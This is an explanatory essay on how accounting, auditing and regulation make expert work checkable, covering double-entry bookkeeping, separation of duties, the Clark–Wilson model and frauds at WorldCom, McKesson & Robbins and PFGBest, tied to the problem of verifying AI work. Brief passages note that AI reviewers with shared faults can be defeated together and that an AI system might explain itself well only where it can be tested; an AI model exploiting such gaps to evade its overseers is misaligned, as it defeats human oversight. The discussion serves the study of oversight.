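# How human institutions make expert work checkable, and what carries over to AI

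## Why some expert work cannot be checked as it stands

People rely on work that they could not have done themselves and cannot judge by looking at it. Shareholders rely on a company's accounts, courts on fingerprint examiners, and drug regulators on results from hospitals that officials may never have visited. Over several centuries, bookkeepers, engineers, scientists and lawyers have developed forms of record that let an outsider test such work, at least in part, such as the double-entry ledger, the standard engineering drawing, the dated laboratory notebook and the monitored clinical trial. How each of these helps the outsider depends on why the work was hard to check.

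The *principal* is the person or body that relies on an expert's work and has to decide whether to accept it. *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the published version of a 2019 talk by Andreas Stuhlmüller of the research organisation Ought, gives the example of a principal who wears glasses and is considering laser eye surgery (LASIK). One expert advises against the operation, saying that the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another recommends it, saying that over ten years it will pay for itself in saved time and avoided costs. The outcome may take years to show which expert was right, and even then it is hard to interpret, because a bad result may come from bad advice or bad luck. The patient also can't go through the experts' full reasoning, having consulted them because they know more.

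The experts' motives can make the problem worse. Ought supposes that the experts care only about a score. This might be a fee that depends on how the patient rates the advice, for a human, or a reward signal, for an AI system in training. A patient who cannot tell good advice from bad will then pay more for whichever sounds better.

Many tasks come with a clear test of success. Anyone can count the territory at the end of a game of Go, or see whether Bob bought the book. Finding a book that will *help* Bob has no such test, because a large part of the job is working out what would count as help. *Checkability* is the degree to which someone who could not do a piece of work, or did not see it done, can find out whether it is right. A Go result is highly checkable, while the advice on surgery is barely checkable.

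A related term, the *generator–verifier gap*, means the difference in difficulty between producing a piece of work and judging whether it is right. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei uses the common example of sudoku, where the solver has to try many candidates but checking a finished grid is trivial. Checking can also be harder than producing. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but nobody knows a quick general method for telling, from the product alone, whether it has exactly two prime factors.

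### Is checking usually easier than doing?

People who delegate for a living tend to assume that expert work can be checked. Wentworth (2023) challenges this assumption in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, part of an AI safety debate over a plan to have AI systems carry out alignment research (research into making AI systems do what people want). He argues that the client's ignorance is the main obstacle to outsourcing any thinking the client could not do. He starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent. The expert explains at length that nobody can draw them, and the client takes this as a yes in principle.

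An expert may give such a client something that looks right and keep quiet about its faults. Client and expert may each wrongly believe that they have understood the other. An honest expert may give up on the instructions, do what seems sensible, and misjudge what the client wants. Hiring a better expert does not solve the problem, because recognising one takes some expertise. Wentworth borrows this point from the essayist Paul Graham, who blamed ugly American cars on executives without the taste to pick a good designer. The client may also never notice the failure, and so not know to correct it at the next attempt.

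In the comments on *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Jonathan Paulson objected that the post's argument "proves way too much", since most white-collar jobs are outsourced thinking. Wentworth answered that in most successful cases the buyer could have done the work, only needed to keep up appearances, or was buying something standardised, such as a simple will. He also credited checks by other experts, since patients fall for placebos but doctors have some idea of what other doctors should be doing.

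Paulson then brought up the iPhone, which Apple's Tim Cook could not have designed, and the airliner, which the head of Boeing could not have designed either. Wentworth replied that what matters is whether the person in charge could do any single piece of the work, that Steve Jobs basically could, and that Boeing's planes are "probably wildly suboptimal". This is a much weaker claim than the one he began with. A plane that is worse than it might have been still flies, and by most people's standards a client who gets one has outsourced successfully. (Wentworth did say that he regards trouble as the default and not as a certainty, and that he expects mild failures more often than total ones.)

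Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, suggested that a non-expert can outsource a project if its success is easy to see, a believable reward can attract people who are able to do it, and the project is possible at all. The commenter's example was Apollo 11, which was very hard to build. Everyone could see the astronauts land and come home, so President Kennedy could have offered $500 million to whoever did it.

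Both camps can be right about the same software job. Simon Fischer pointed out that a client clicks around a new program to see whether it works. Wentworth countered with the example of his uncle, who is in the septic business and hired someone to write an app to keep track of customers. The app was a mess. Fischer replied that you don't have to be a programmer to see that an app is slow and buggy, and Wentworth agreed that his uncle had seen it. The uncle could judge the finished app up to a point, but he could not pick out a competent developer beforehand, and he could not afford to pay for one app after another until he found one.

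A client can judge expert work only up to a point, because some faults do not show. Wei remarks that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, while a user can quickly tell whether it is working. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, describes getting a big chunk of code back from a contractor and having no practical way to confirm that it does what he wanted and has no security holes. Both examples involve software, but a user can see that a page loads by visiting it once, whereas "no security holes" is a claim about everything an attacker might ever try. Someone who finds a hole can prove it by breaking in, so a client who could never confirm that work is free of flaws can often confirm a rival expert's claim to have found one, though this does not help with flaws that nobody has found.

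In the 2024 post, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to how common the hard cases are. He claims that if he looked closely at almost any object in his house, such as the keyboard or the fridge, he would find it bad in ways he had not known to look for, and that manufacturers have no reason to fix what buyers do not notice. He offers no count, and one commenter replied that a buyer with little time can do well out of a product that somebody with more time could improve. Vanessa Kosoy's review of the 2023 post makes the broadest case for the other side. She argues that open debate would not work at all if people could not recognise good ideas more easily than invent them. She still grants that a layman cannot tell whether an AI system that explains itself well on questions with known answers will keep doing so where nobody can test it.

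The moon landing and the iPhone prove that buyers without expertise can accept expert work when success is obvious and comes soon. They are weak evidence of how common such work is, because people most readily commission projects that are easy to judge. Wentworth's examples show that faults survive where the buyer does not know to look. In his best example, 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product, which is launched once and fails. The worker who made one of those parts, a yellow connector, cannot tell even afterwards whether he did his job correctly. He could have told if someone had tested each part before assembly and kept the results.

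### Changing the form of the work

In that example, only the tests and records make the connector checkable; it is no easier to build or understand than before. The product of two primes is a simpler case. If the sender includes the two factors, the recipient can multiply them and run a quick test that each is prime. Medicine went through the same change on a larger scale. DirectedEvolution observes that researchers could show the value of the mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 by running a conventional trial. Louis XV could offer plenty of money and status for a smallpox vaccine, but nobody in his day had a standard way to tell whether a treatment worked.

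Ought proposed making answers to open-ended questions checkable by splitting the questions into smaller ones. A patient deciding whether to have eye surgery cannot judge an expert's list of the factors that matter, but can read the ten most relevant Reddit posts and check whether the expert reported them correctly, and can do the same with the latest clinical trial. After enough of these checks, the patient can compare two lists of factors, then two comparisons of surgery with glasses, and finally the answers "yes" and "no". Ought called this factored evaluation and set up experiments to test it. One question was whether Project Habakkuk, a wartime British plan for an aircraft carrier made of ice and wood pulp, could have worked. A judge had to decide without reading the source article, relying on a chain of judges who put ever smaller questions to experts who had read it. Even at the smallest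 questions, a judge can only check an answer against its source, and the source may be wrong. The patient can confirm that the Reddit posts mention cost and complications, but not that the posts are accurate.

The historian Theodore Porter argued in his 1995 book *Trust in Numbers* that experts adopt explicit rules and numbers largely because outsiders distrust them. Porter explains in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) that a close-knit group can rely on skill, unspoken understanding and personal trust, while a larger public wants standards it can hold strangers to. In his plainest example, a government could let wise officials set each citizen's tax bill. They might conceivably do better than the tax code, but the public would soon suspect them of abusing their power.

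In the 1920s and 1930s, some leaders of American accounting argued that figures alone never give investors enough information and often mislead them, so the public would do better to rely on professional judgement. But regulators wanted standard categories, and the profession had to set up its own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything. The accountants had a point, as Porter acknowledges, because legal accounts can be thoroughly misleading.

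Porter's longest example is cost-benefit analysis, which the US Army Corps of Engineers worked out before economists took it over. From 1936 the law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before anyone could authorise it. Utilities and railways, which disliked public dams and canals, sent people to congressional hearings to make the Corps explain its sampling, freight forecasts and interest rates. The Corps then disputed with the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, over who should dam the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the decision depend on the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits, but the two agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. The dispute lasted more than a decade and convinced officials that they needed uniform methods. In *Trust in numbers*, an essay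 written 25 years after the book, Porter calls his story one of "ineluctable distrust" and adds that the engineers had taken up cost-benefit rules reluctantly.

Experts in a stronger position kept their discretion. *In Numbers We Trust* (Ravetz, 1997), a review of Porter's book, recounts how Victorian accountants and actuaries fended off standard accounting for insurance firms despite serious scandals, partly by arguing that too much openness would alarm the public. High-energy physicists also rely more on their detailed knowledge of one another than on refereed publication. These contrasts are good evidence for Porter, because British and American accountants worked with the same kind of figures but differed in how far outsiders could make them explain themselves. Still, these are only a handful of histories, and they bear much more on why experts accept rules than on whether the rules lead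 to better decisions. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen suspects that the rules can lead to worse ones. *Book review* (2024), a blog essay on Porter, summarizes his argument that experts who have to justify themselves to non-experts end up making the decisions that non-experts can follow.

### Four questions to put to a record

The Kings River agencies could each do their sums correctly and still disagree about the dam, so something besides correct sums must have mattered. An invoice shows more simply what else matters. Suppose a quarry bills a building firm for four 10-tonne lorry loads of gravel, which is 40 tonnes at £25 a tonne, or £1,000 in all.

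*Internal consistency* means that the records agree with one another. A clerk who knows nothing about gravel can confirm that the multiplication on an invoice is right, that the firm's purchase order has the same quantity and price, and that nobody has already paid an invoice with this number. These checks catch slips and clumsy frauds, but the records can all agree even if the gravel was never delivered.

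*External consistency* is the agreement of the records with the things in the world that they describe. Here somebody has to walk into the yard and look at the heap, or ask the haulage company how many trips its driver made. (The computer scientists David Clark and David Wilson later built both kinds of consistency into a model of computer security.)

*Validity* is whether a method, properly carried out and recorded, gives right answers at a known error rate. The quarry counts every load as 10 tonnes. If drivers tend to leave before the lorry is full, four lorries may really have come and the firm may still have only 34 tonnes of gravel. Checking this one invoice more carefully won't reveal the problem, so someone has to weigh many loads on an accurate scale and see how often, and by how much, the figure of 10 is wrong.

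Buyers of air conditioners face the same difficulty with an official American efficiency rating. According to *Preregistration*, a post from an argument between Wentworth and Christiano about single-hose units, 80% of the rating's weight falls on tests where indoor and outdoor temperatures differ by only 3°F (1.6°C). Even if a laboratory follows the procedure exactly, buyers learn little about how well a unit works on a hot afternoon.

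Finally, a record is weak evidence if forging it costs less than doing the work. Anyone with a word processor can forge the quarry's invoice in ten minutes, for much less than the £1,000 the gravel would cost. If the firm also requires a ticket from an independent weighbridge and a signature from its own storekeeper, the cheat has to forge or buy both, and delivering the gravel may become cheaper.

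AI systems raise the same problem, because they can produce expert-looking work faster than people can read it, often in fields those people could not judge anyway. The checker may also be an AI system. The hardest case is checking an AI system's alignment. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* noted that developers can ultimately measure a system's capabilities by fairly objective results such as revenue, but have only human judgement, which may be faulty, to assess its alignment.

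## Double-entry bookkeeping and the separation of duties

Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction in at least two accounts, with equal debits and credits. Anyone who can add can then test the accounts for internal consistency, but this test misses a lot. Much of the protection firms got from double entry came from having different people keep different books.

The security engineer Ross Anderson traces double-entry bookkeeping to medieval firms that had outgrown the families that owned them, in his 2020 textbook chapter *Banking and Bookkeeping*. In his account, the owners had to hire managers from outside, and double entry developed to control the risk of fraud. This account is plausible but not settled. Historians have found double-entry records from Jewish merchants in twelfth-century Cairo. The accounting historian Alan Sangster finds the method in a Florentine bankers' ledger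 of 1211 and says the reason it emerged is unknown, in *The emergence of double entry bookkeeping*. His earlier paper, *The Genesis of Double Entry Bookkeeping*, concludes that it most likely began in a bank, probably in Florence.

In 1494, the friar and mathematician Luca Pacioli published the first book on double-entry bookkeeping, which described how Venetian merchants kept their accounts. Sangster and Santini (2022) argue in *Lost in translation* that these merchants needed double entry because they traded mostly on credit. A merchant had to know quickly how much credit he had and be able to prove it. Each entry in his ledger pointed to the matching entry in another account and to the supporting evidence, so a reader could trace a figure back to its source. Two merchants who had done business together also knew what should be in each other's books.

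### A small ledger

Suppose an owner puts £1,000 into a new shop, buys stock for £600 on credit, sells all of it for £900 in cash, and then pays the supplier. A debit is an entry on the left-hand side of an account and a credit is an entry on the right. Debits increase what the shop owns and what it has spent, while credits increase what it owes, what the owner has put in and what it has earned. In this table, debits are positive and credits are negative:

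| Entry | Cash | Stock | Supplier | Owner's capital | Sales | Cost of goods sold | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner puts in money | +1,000 | | | −1,000 | | | 0 |
| Shop buys stock on credit | | +600 | −600 | | | | 0 |
| Shop sells the stock | +900 | | | | −900 | | 0 |
| Stock leaves the shop | | −600 | | | | +600 | 0 |
| Shop pays the supplier | −600 | | +600 | | | | 0 |
| **Balance** | **+1,300** | **0** | **0** | **−1,000** | **−900** | **+600** | **0** |

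The sale needs two entries because the shop gains £900 in cash and also loses stock that cost it £600. To check the ledger, the bookkeeper lists the balances in two columns and adds them up. This list is the *trial balance*:

| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 1,300 | |
| Cost of goods sold | 600 | |
| Owner's capital | | 1,000 |
| Sales | | 900 |
| **Total** | **1,900** | **1,900** |

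Sales of £900 less costs of £600 give a profit of £300. The shop also ends with £1,300 in cash, no stock and no debts, which is £300 more than the owner put in.

The two columns of a trial balance agree because every entry sums to zero. If entry $k$ changes account $i$ by $x_{ik}$, then $\sum_i x_{ik} = 0$ for every $k$. The balance of account $i$ is $b_i = \sum_k x_{ik}$, so $\sum_i b_i = 0$. However many accounts a firm has, the trial balance tests only this one equation, so it exposes a mistake only if the mistake does not sum to zero.

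One-sided entries fail the test. If the bookkeeper records the £900 in cash but forgets to credit sales, the debits come to £1,900 and the credits to £1,000. An entry on the wrong side leaves a difference of twice its amount.

Swapped digits also show up if they affect only one side. If the bookkeeper debits £540 to one account but credits £450 to the other, the columns differ by £90. The difference is always divisible by 9, because swapping neighbouring digits $a$ and $b$ changes a number by $(10a+b)-(10b+a)=9(a-b)$, times some power of ten. A bookkeeper who finds such a difference will look for swapped digits first, although other errors can also produce one, since one whole number in nine is divisible by 9.

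The trial balance misses any mistake that sums to zero:

- **Omitted entries.** If the bookkeeper forgets to record the stock leaving the shop, the ledger has £1,300 in cash and £600 in stock, and the columns still come to £1,900 each. The shelves are empty, and the profit looks like £900 when it is really £300.
- **Duplicated entries.** Entering the supplier's invoice twice adds £600 to the stock and £600 to the debts, so both columns rise to £2,500.
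- **Misclassified entries.** The bookkeeper can debit the electricity bill to shop equipment, which turns an expense into an asset and raises the profit.
- **Invented entries.** A sale on credit to a customer who does not exist adds the same amount to both columns.
- **Offsetting errors.** If the bookkeeper puts £50 too much into a debit balance and, by an unrelated slip, £50 too much into a credit balance, the columns still agree.

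To find these mistakes, somebody has to count the stock, read the invoices or ask the customers what they owe. The recorded cash balance can be false too, so auditors ask the bank directly to confirm it.

Even so, the zero-sum rule makes theft harder to hide. A cashier who pockets £200 leaves the drawer £200 short of the ledger. To hide the theft, he has to credit cash with £200 and debit some other account, where somebody else may notice the entry. Anderson makes the same point about a bank programmer, who can't add money to his own account without taking it from another.

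### Different clerks, different books

According to Anderson, different clerks kept the different books in all but the smallest firms. Suppose the cashier tries to cover his £200 theft by recording that a customer has returned goods for a cash refund. The clerk in charge of stock will notice that no goods came back, so the cashier needs that clerk's help. This is called *separation of duties*, which means splitting a task among people so that no single person can both commit and conceal a fraud.

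Banks also check their books against physical cash. Each cashier counts the banknotes in the tray and compares the total with the cash ledger before locking the notes in the vault overnight. Inspectors may arrive without warning and require staff to balance every book before anyone goes home.

Double-entry bookkeeping can lose the protection of separated duties when it moves to a computer. If all the ledgers are views of one database, an administrator with a database editor may be able to bypass the controls by changing both sides of an entry together, so that the trial balance still works out. The clerks' separate permissions may be enforced only by the screens they use. Anderson also describes a cashier who found that his bank did not audit changes of address. He could change a customer's address, issue an extra bank card, and change the address back.

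Two-person approval also helps less if one attack can defeat both people. Anderson notes that an outsider may find it easier to take over two clerks' computers than to corrupt two clerks, especially if the computers have the same configuration. AI reviewers that share faults have a similar problem.

Anderson distinguishes two ways of separating duties. *Dual control* means that two people must approve the same act, as when a bank requires two managers to issue a guarantee. *Functional separation* means that different people do different parts of a transaction, as when one clerk orders goods, another records their arrival and a third matches the invoice to both records. He thinks functional separation is often more important, because it divides knowledge as well as access. But somebody has to understand the whole system, and he estimates that a real bank may have thirty or forty people it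 has to trust.

People whose work is checked against a firm's ledger may also need protection from errors in it. The British Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon to control the shopkeepers who ran most of its branches. Bugs in Horizon produced debts that shopkeepers did not owe, and some people went to prison for frauds they had not committed. Separating duties among branch staff would not have corrected the bugs. Many legal systems presume that an accounting system works unless someone produces evidence that it doesn't. The shopkeepers' lawyers had to spend much of their effort forcing the Post Office to let their experts examine the software. In December 2019, 587 shopkeepers won an apology and £58 million, and the judge found that Horizon was "not remotely robust".

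### The Clark–Wilson model

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned these practices into a model of computer security. Military security was mainly about keeping secrets, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worried more about fraud and error in their records. Their paper led to a workshop that October, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* presents the paper as a foundation for further work on integrity models.

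The model's first requirement is the *well-formed transaction*. Users can change balances only by running approved procedures, such as "record a sale", which update all the affected accounts together and keep the books in balance. A separate procedure tests the records, much as a trial balance does. Information from outside, such as a supplier's invoice, must pass through an approved procedure before it enters the protected records.

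The system also keeps a list of who may run which procedure on which records. A storekeeper might be allowed to record a delivery in the stock account but not to pay the supplier. The list has to separate duties, and only a few designated people, such as security officers, can change it.

Every procedure also writes to an append-only log, which users can add to but not edit or erase. The log contains enough detail for an auditor to reconstruct each transaction. Bookkeepers did much the same on paper by writing in ink and correcting mistakes with new entries. Whoever runs the computer may still be able to alter the log, so later designs make tampering evident.

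Anderson points out that the model keeps the books in balance but doesn't ensure that the transactions are correct. A bank teller can still credit a customer's deposit to the wrong account. The model also requires "appropriate" separation of duties without defining it, and Anderson found little systematic guidance on this in the accounting literature. He reports that the big audit firms give their clients checklists of controls, about 300 for a typical company, and that many of these controls do little to reduce risk.

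Clark and Wilson's purchasing example shows why well-formed transactions need separation of duties. They divided a purchase into four steps: authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. If one employee of the shop could do all four, he could order £600 of stock from a fictitious company whose bank account is his own, record a delivery that never came, enter an invoice he typed himself and approve the payment.

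| Entry | Cash | Stock | Supplier | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee records the false delivery and invoice | | +600 | −600 | 0 |
| Employee pays the false supplier | −600 | | +600 | 0 |

Both entries are well formed. The shop's cash falls from £1,300 to £700 and its recorded stock rises from nothing to £600, so the trial balance still comes to £1,900 on each side. A count of the shelves would expose the fraud. But if the employee can also write the stock off as spoiled, he can move the £600 from stock to an expense account, and the count will agree with the ledger, leaving the owner with an unexplained loss.

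If different people perform the four steps, the employee needs a storekeeper who will sign for goods that never arrived, and an honest storekeeper will stop the fraud by refusing. The employee also has to get the invoice and payment past two other colleagues.

Clark and Wilson proposed assigning people to tasks at random to make collusion riskier. Suppose the shop has grown into a firm with ten storekeepers, and one of them will sign for missing goods. If the buyer can choose the storekeeper, the pair can repeat the fraud as often as they like. If the firm picks one at random for each delivery, the buyer has a one in ten chance of getting his accomplice, and a one in a thousand chance of getting him three times in a row. The firm has to pick after the buyer places the order, or the buyer can wait to order until his accomplice is on duty.

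Banks use randomness in similar ways. Anderson says that banks in the English-speaking world once dismissed about 1% of their staff each year, typically for minor embezzlement. He says fewer are dismissed now that most staff work in call centres, where the system assigns customers at random, so staff cannot easily collude with a friend. He gives no figures for the fall, and call centres also changed other things, including how staff access customers' records.

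### WorldCom

The American telephone company WorldCom had separate departments for accounting entries, for its register of assets and for tracking capital spending, but senior executives still falsified its accounts from 1999 to 2002. WorldCom's board asked three new directors to investigate, and their *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) identified more than $9 billion in false or unsupported entries. They could not interview Bernard Ebbers (the chief executive), Scott Sullivan (the chief financial officer) or David Myers (the controller), so their account of who ordered what rests on documents and other people's testimony.

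The best-known entries concerned line costs, the costs of carrying calls and data, which made up about half of WorldCom's expenses. In 1999 and 2000 the company reduced its reported line costs by about $3.3 billion by improperly releasing money it had set aside for expected bills. When those reserves ran low, it started moving line costs into asset accounts. Accounting rules allow a firm to *capitalise* the cost of something like a new cable, which means recording it as an asset and spreading the cost over the years of its use. WorldCom's line costs did not qualify because they were ordinary running expenses.

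The entries were simple. In the second quarter of 2001, for example, a member of the accounting department took $560 million off line costs and added $560 million to "Construction in Progress". The books still balanced, just as they would if the shopkeeper recorded an electricity bill as equipment. WorldCom reported a pre-tax profit of $159 million for the quarter, but without this entry it would have reported a loss of $401 million. Over five quarters it capitalised about $3.5 billion of line costs, which kept the reported figure at about 42% of revenue when it would typically have been above 50%.

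Capital spending normally needed a formal authorisation, and these entries had none. Staff in the other two departments noticed the entries because the missing authorisations forced them to adjust their own records by hand. To account for the first quarter's $544 million, the head of Property Accounting created ten assets worth exactly $54.4 million each, labelled "SS Capacity". Staff told the investigators that this stood for "Scott Sullivan Prepaid Capacity". In the third quarter, Myers gave Capital Reporting the amount on a Post-it note that read "Assume $742 million".

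Some employees eventually refused to take part. Brian Higgins, a manager in Capital Reporting, would not allocate the fourth-quarter entry among the lines of business, so his superior did it. The head of Property Accounting refused to book the first-quarter entry in 2002, and two weeks later Betty Vinson in General Accounting booked it. Employees feared that forceful objections would cost them their jobs. Separation of duties requires several people to cooperate, and they had to here, but the executives who wanted the entries had power over the people who could refuse. Anderson observes that all the famous financial frauds of nine figures and up have involved senior insiders.

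The division of work did leave inconsistent records. In December 2001 Capital Reporting sent the internal auditors a chart of capital spending for the first three quarters. It listed $2.3 billion under "Corporate", compared with $2.9 billion for the department that ran WorldCom's entire network. An internal auditor asked what the corporate projects were, but Beresford and colleagues could not establish what answer he got. In the final audit report the figure was cut to $174 million, with a footnote that this excluded line costs and some other items. The audit covered operations, and the internal auditors left the financial statements to the outside firm, Arthur Andersen. Sales representatives from the equipment maker Nortel also asked why they were not getting a fair share of WorldCom's reported spending.

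The internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, resumed their review of capital spending in May 2002. On 29 May they asked the head of Capital Reporting why several internal reports disagreed. He said that part of the difference was "prepaid capacity", which had been running at about $800 million a quarter, and referred them to Myers. Myers tried to discourage the audit, and Sullivan asked Cooper to delay it until the third quarter, but she continued.

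Access to the accounting system made a large difference. In July 2001 Myers told an employee not to let the internal auditors see the corporate adjustments. In 2002 one of Cooper's auditors, Gene Morse, got into the journal entry system and quickly found the first improper entry because it was such a large, round number. A manager outside the audit team had found similar entries that spring, within minutes of getting full access.

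On 17 June Cooper and a colleague went to Vinson, who had made one of the entries, and asked what it was for. She said she did not know and that her superiors would have the supporting documentation. Her director sent them to Myers, who said he had none and was not going to create any. WorldCom announced the improper transfers on 25 June and filed for bankruptcy less than a month later.

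## Confirming a record with an outside party

WorldCom's controller had no documents to support the entry he was asked about. A more careful fraudster forges invoices, shipping papers and bank statements to match the books, so auditors write to the company's bank, customers and suppliers and ask what they hold or owe. *External confirmation* is evidence that a checker gets directly from an outside party rather than through the party being checked.

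An American auditing treatise of 1912 already stressed confirming bank deposits and customers' debts with an outside party, according to the PCAOB (2023), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies. But this became standard practice in the United States only after the McKesson & Robbins fraud came to light in 1938.

### McKesson & Robbins

The president of McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, was living under a false name. So were three of his brothers, two of whom worked there as assistant treasurer and head of the stock department, while the third helped from outside. Together they used seven dummy firms to fake a large trade in crude drugs. On paper, McKesson bought the drugs from five Canadian suppliers, which stored them until an agency called W. W. Smith & Co. sold them abroad. A private finance house, Manning & Company, supposedly collected the money. The American Institute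 of Accountants (1939) summarised the evidence for its members while the official hearings were still going on.

At the end of 1937, the balance sheet showed $25.8 million due from customers and $44.3 million of inventory. About $9 million of the customer debts and $10 million of the inventory did not exist.

The auditors, Price Waterhouse, spent 21,000 hours on that year's accounts. They compared customers' balances with invoices, shipping notices and later payments, and the papers agreed because the brothers had forged them. The auditors did not write to the customers, because the president had asked them not to and they thought it unnecessary. The foreign customers seemed to pay well, and W. W. Smith had guaranteed the debts against losses of up to $900,000. When Price Waterhouse took the job in 1924, it had agreed not to inspect the stock or write to debtors (Baxter, 1999, *McKesson &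 Robbins*).

The auditors did get letters confirming how much stock the five suppliers held, and these came by post straight to the auditors' own offices. The letters were forgeries too. Direct delivery did not help, because the people who sent them were part of the fraud.

The American Institute of Accountants changed its rules in 1939. The first of its *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948) told auditors to write to customers and attend the stock count, wherever this was "practicable and reasonable" and the sums were significant. If an outside warehouse held the stock, a letter from the warehouse was enough, unless the stock made up a large share of the company's assets. In that case the auditor had to make further inquiries, which would have covered the Canadian suppliers. The Institute still maintained in the same document that existing methods had proved sufficient "with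 very few exceptions".

### How a bank confirmation works

Suppose a company's ledger shows £5 million in a bank account that holds only £1 million. The auditor wants to get the bank's own figure, and the company wants to prevent that.

The auditor should first get the bank's address from a source the company does not control, such as the bank's published contact details. If the auditor copies it from a bank statement the company supplied, the company may have changed the address along with the balance.

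The auditor should then write the request and post it. If the company's staff do this, they can throw the letter away or send it to an accomplice.

The person who answers should be able to see the account and have no reason to lie about it. The wording of the request also matters. If the form gives the £5 million and asks the bank to agree, a busy clerk may sign without looking. A blank form, where the clerk has to fill in the balance, gives better evidence but gets fewer replies. A *negative* request is weaker than either because it asks for an answer only if the figure is wrong, so an auditor who hears nothing can't tell whether the bank agreed with the figure or never read the letter.

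The outside party has to reply directly to the auditor. Otherwise, the company can replace a reply that honestly states £1 million with a forged one that states £5 million. If the auditor receives the honest figure and asks the company to explain it, the company gets another chance to forge a reply.

The company may need to control only one of these steps. A reply is evidence to the extent that the auditor would be less likely to receive it if the money were missing:

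$$\text{strength of a clean reply} = \frac{P(\text{clean reply} \mid \text{money is there})}{P(\text{clean reply} \mid \text{money is missing})}$$

If the bank is honest and the letters travel by a secure route, the bank is very unlikely to confirm a false record. If a competent forger controls the route, the probability of a clean reply is close to 1 whether the record is true or false, so the ratio of the two probabilities is also close to 1. The auditor then learns almost nothing from the replies, even if they come back clean every year.

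### PFGBest

Peregrine Financial Group, which traded as PFGBest, was a futures broker in Cedar Falls, Iowa. Its founder and only shareholder, Russell Wasendorf, stole from the bank account that held his customers' money. According to Accounting Today's *The End of a 20-Year-Old Fraud*, he insisted that all mail from the bank come to him unopened, and only he could see the account online.

Wasendorf intercepted the letters that regulators sent to U.S. Bank and replied with forgeries, according to farmdoc daily (2016), a University of Illinois publication. He used a scanner and Photoshop to alter the figures on the bank's statements and to replace its return address with PO Box 706, which he had rented in Cedar Falls to intercept the letters. Farmdoc daily dates the systematic forgery to 2006, but Wasendorf wrote in his confession that he had begun nearly twenty years before he was caught.

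The CFTC (2013), the federal futures regulator, traced one of these letters in its case against PFGBest's outside auditor, Jeannie Veraja-Snelling. PFGBest's accounting staff prepared the request, chose the recipient and gave her the envelope, which she posted to Wasendorf's post office box. He forged a bank employee's signature and confirmed the false balance. The firm's 2011 accounts were overstated by more than $215 million. Posting the letter herself gave no protection because she had let the company choose the address. The CFTC also found that she had missed Wasendorf's exclusive control of the customer account, and it permanently barred her from practising before it.

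The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, also audited PFGBest. In 2011, U.S. Bank correctly replied to the NFA that the account held about $7 million. The auditors had expected more than $200 million, so they asked PFGBest's management about the difference. Several days later, they received a fax on U.S. Bank letterhead giving a balance of more than $218 million, and the NFA accepted it.

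At a Senate hearing in August 2012, senators asked why nobody had telephoned the bank. The regulator answered that a call is weaker evidence than a written confirmation. That is a poor reason not to call when two written confirmations disagree by over $200 million, and Accounting Today makes a similar objection. Under the professional rules for ordinary audits, auditors were supposed to follow up a faxed confirmation with a call and ask for the original by post, but those rules did not necessarily bind a regulator.

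After the collapse, the NFA hired the consultancy Berkeley Research Group (BRG) to examine its audits. BRG reviewed more than 190,000 documents and interviewed 32 people, including Wasendorf. RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* (2013), a brokerage blog post very critical of the NFA, quotes and summarises the findings. BRG thought the audits competent overall and said the staff had dutifully carried out the required procedures. But the junior auditor who handled the $7 million reply accepted the "corrected" copy without question and assumed a supervisor would deal with the matter. The supervisor never compared the bank's figure with the firm's. The auditors also did not realise that only Wasendorf saw the bank's statements. Of the 23 people who had worked on PFGBest's audits since 1995, 18 had come straight from college.

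In 2012 the NFA pressed Wasendorf to authorise electronic confirmation through Confirmation.com, a service that checks the identities of the auditor and the bank and carries the request and reply between them. Wasendorf finally agreed. On 9 July he attempted suicide, leaving a signed confession, and PFGBest collapsed the next day. A court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

Much of the press coverage of this ending came from Brian Fox, the founder of Confirmation.com, who had a service to sell. Fortune's *Preventing a Peregrine repeat for less than a dollar a day* relies heavily on him, and the accounting professor it quotes had worked on a research project with his company. Farmdoc daily also attributes the exposure to the switch from paper, so that explanation does not rest on Fox alone. It is less clear who deserves the credit. The NFA's chairman said its auditors had uncovered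 the fraud by insisting on the authorisation. But an NFA director told BRG that Bank of America had stopped accepting paper requests after 2008, and RCM Alternatives concludes that outsiders forced the method on the NFA.

The case is weaker evidence for electronic confirmation than Fox's account suggests. The bank's paper reply in 2011 was correct, and a call to the bank's public number could have settled the matter a year earlier. Wasendorf's real difficulty in 2012 was that he could no longer supply the bank's address. A shared service also has weaknesses. Fortune noted that Confirmation.com had almost no competitors and no regulator formally supervised it, so a flaw in its checks could affect thousands of audits at once.

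### Parmalat and Wirecard

Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, collapsed in December 2003 after Bank of America disowned a letter that appeared to confirm nearly €4 billion in the account of a Parmalat subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. The account did not exist. The subsidiary's auditor, Grant Thornton's Italian member firm, had asked for a confirmation, but according to press reports the request went through Parmalat's own mail. As with PFGBest, the bank was real and honest, but the letter did not come from it. Grant Thornton said it was also a victim.

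The German payments company Wirecard claimed that a trustee held €1.9 billion for it at two banks in the Philippines, but the money was missing. In June 2020 both banks said the documents supporting this claim were false, and Wirecard's auditor, EY, refused to approve the 2019 accounts. The Financial Times then reported that in earlier years EY had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard instead of asking a bank in Singapore directly about large sums Wirecard was supposed to have there. The PCAOB cites that report and calls EY's conduct only a "potential failure".

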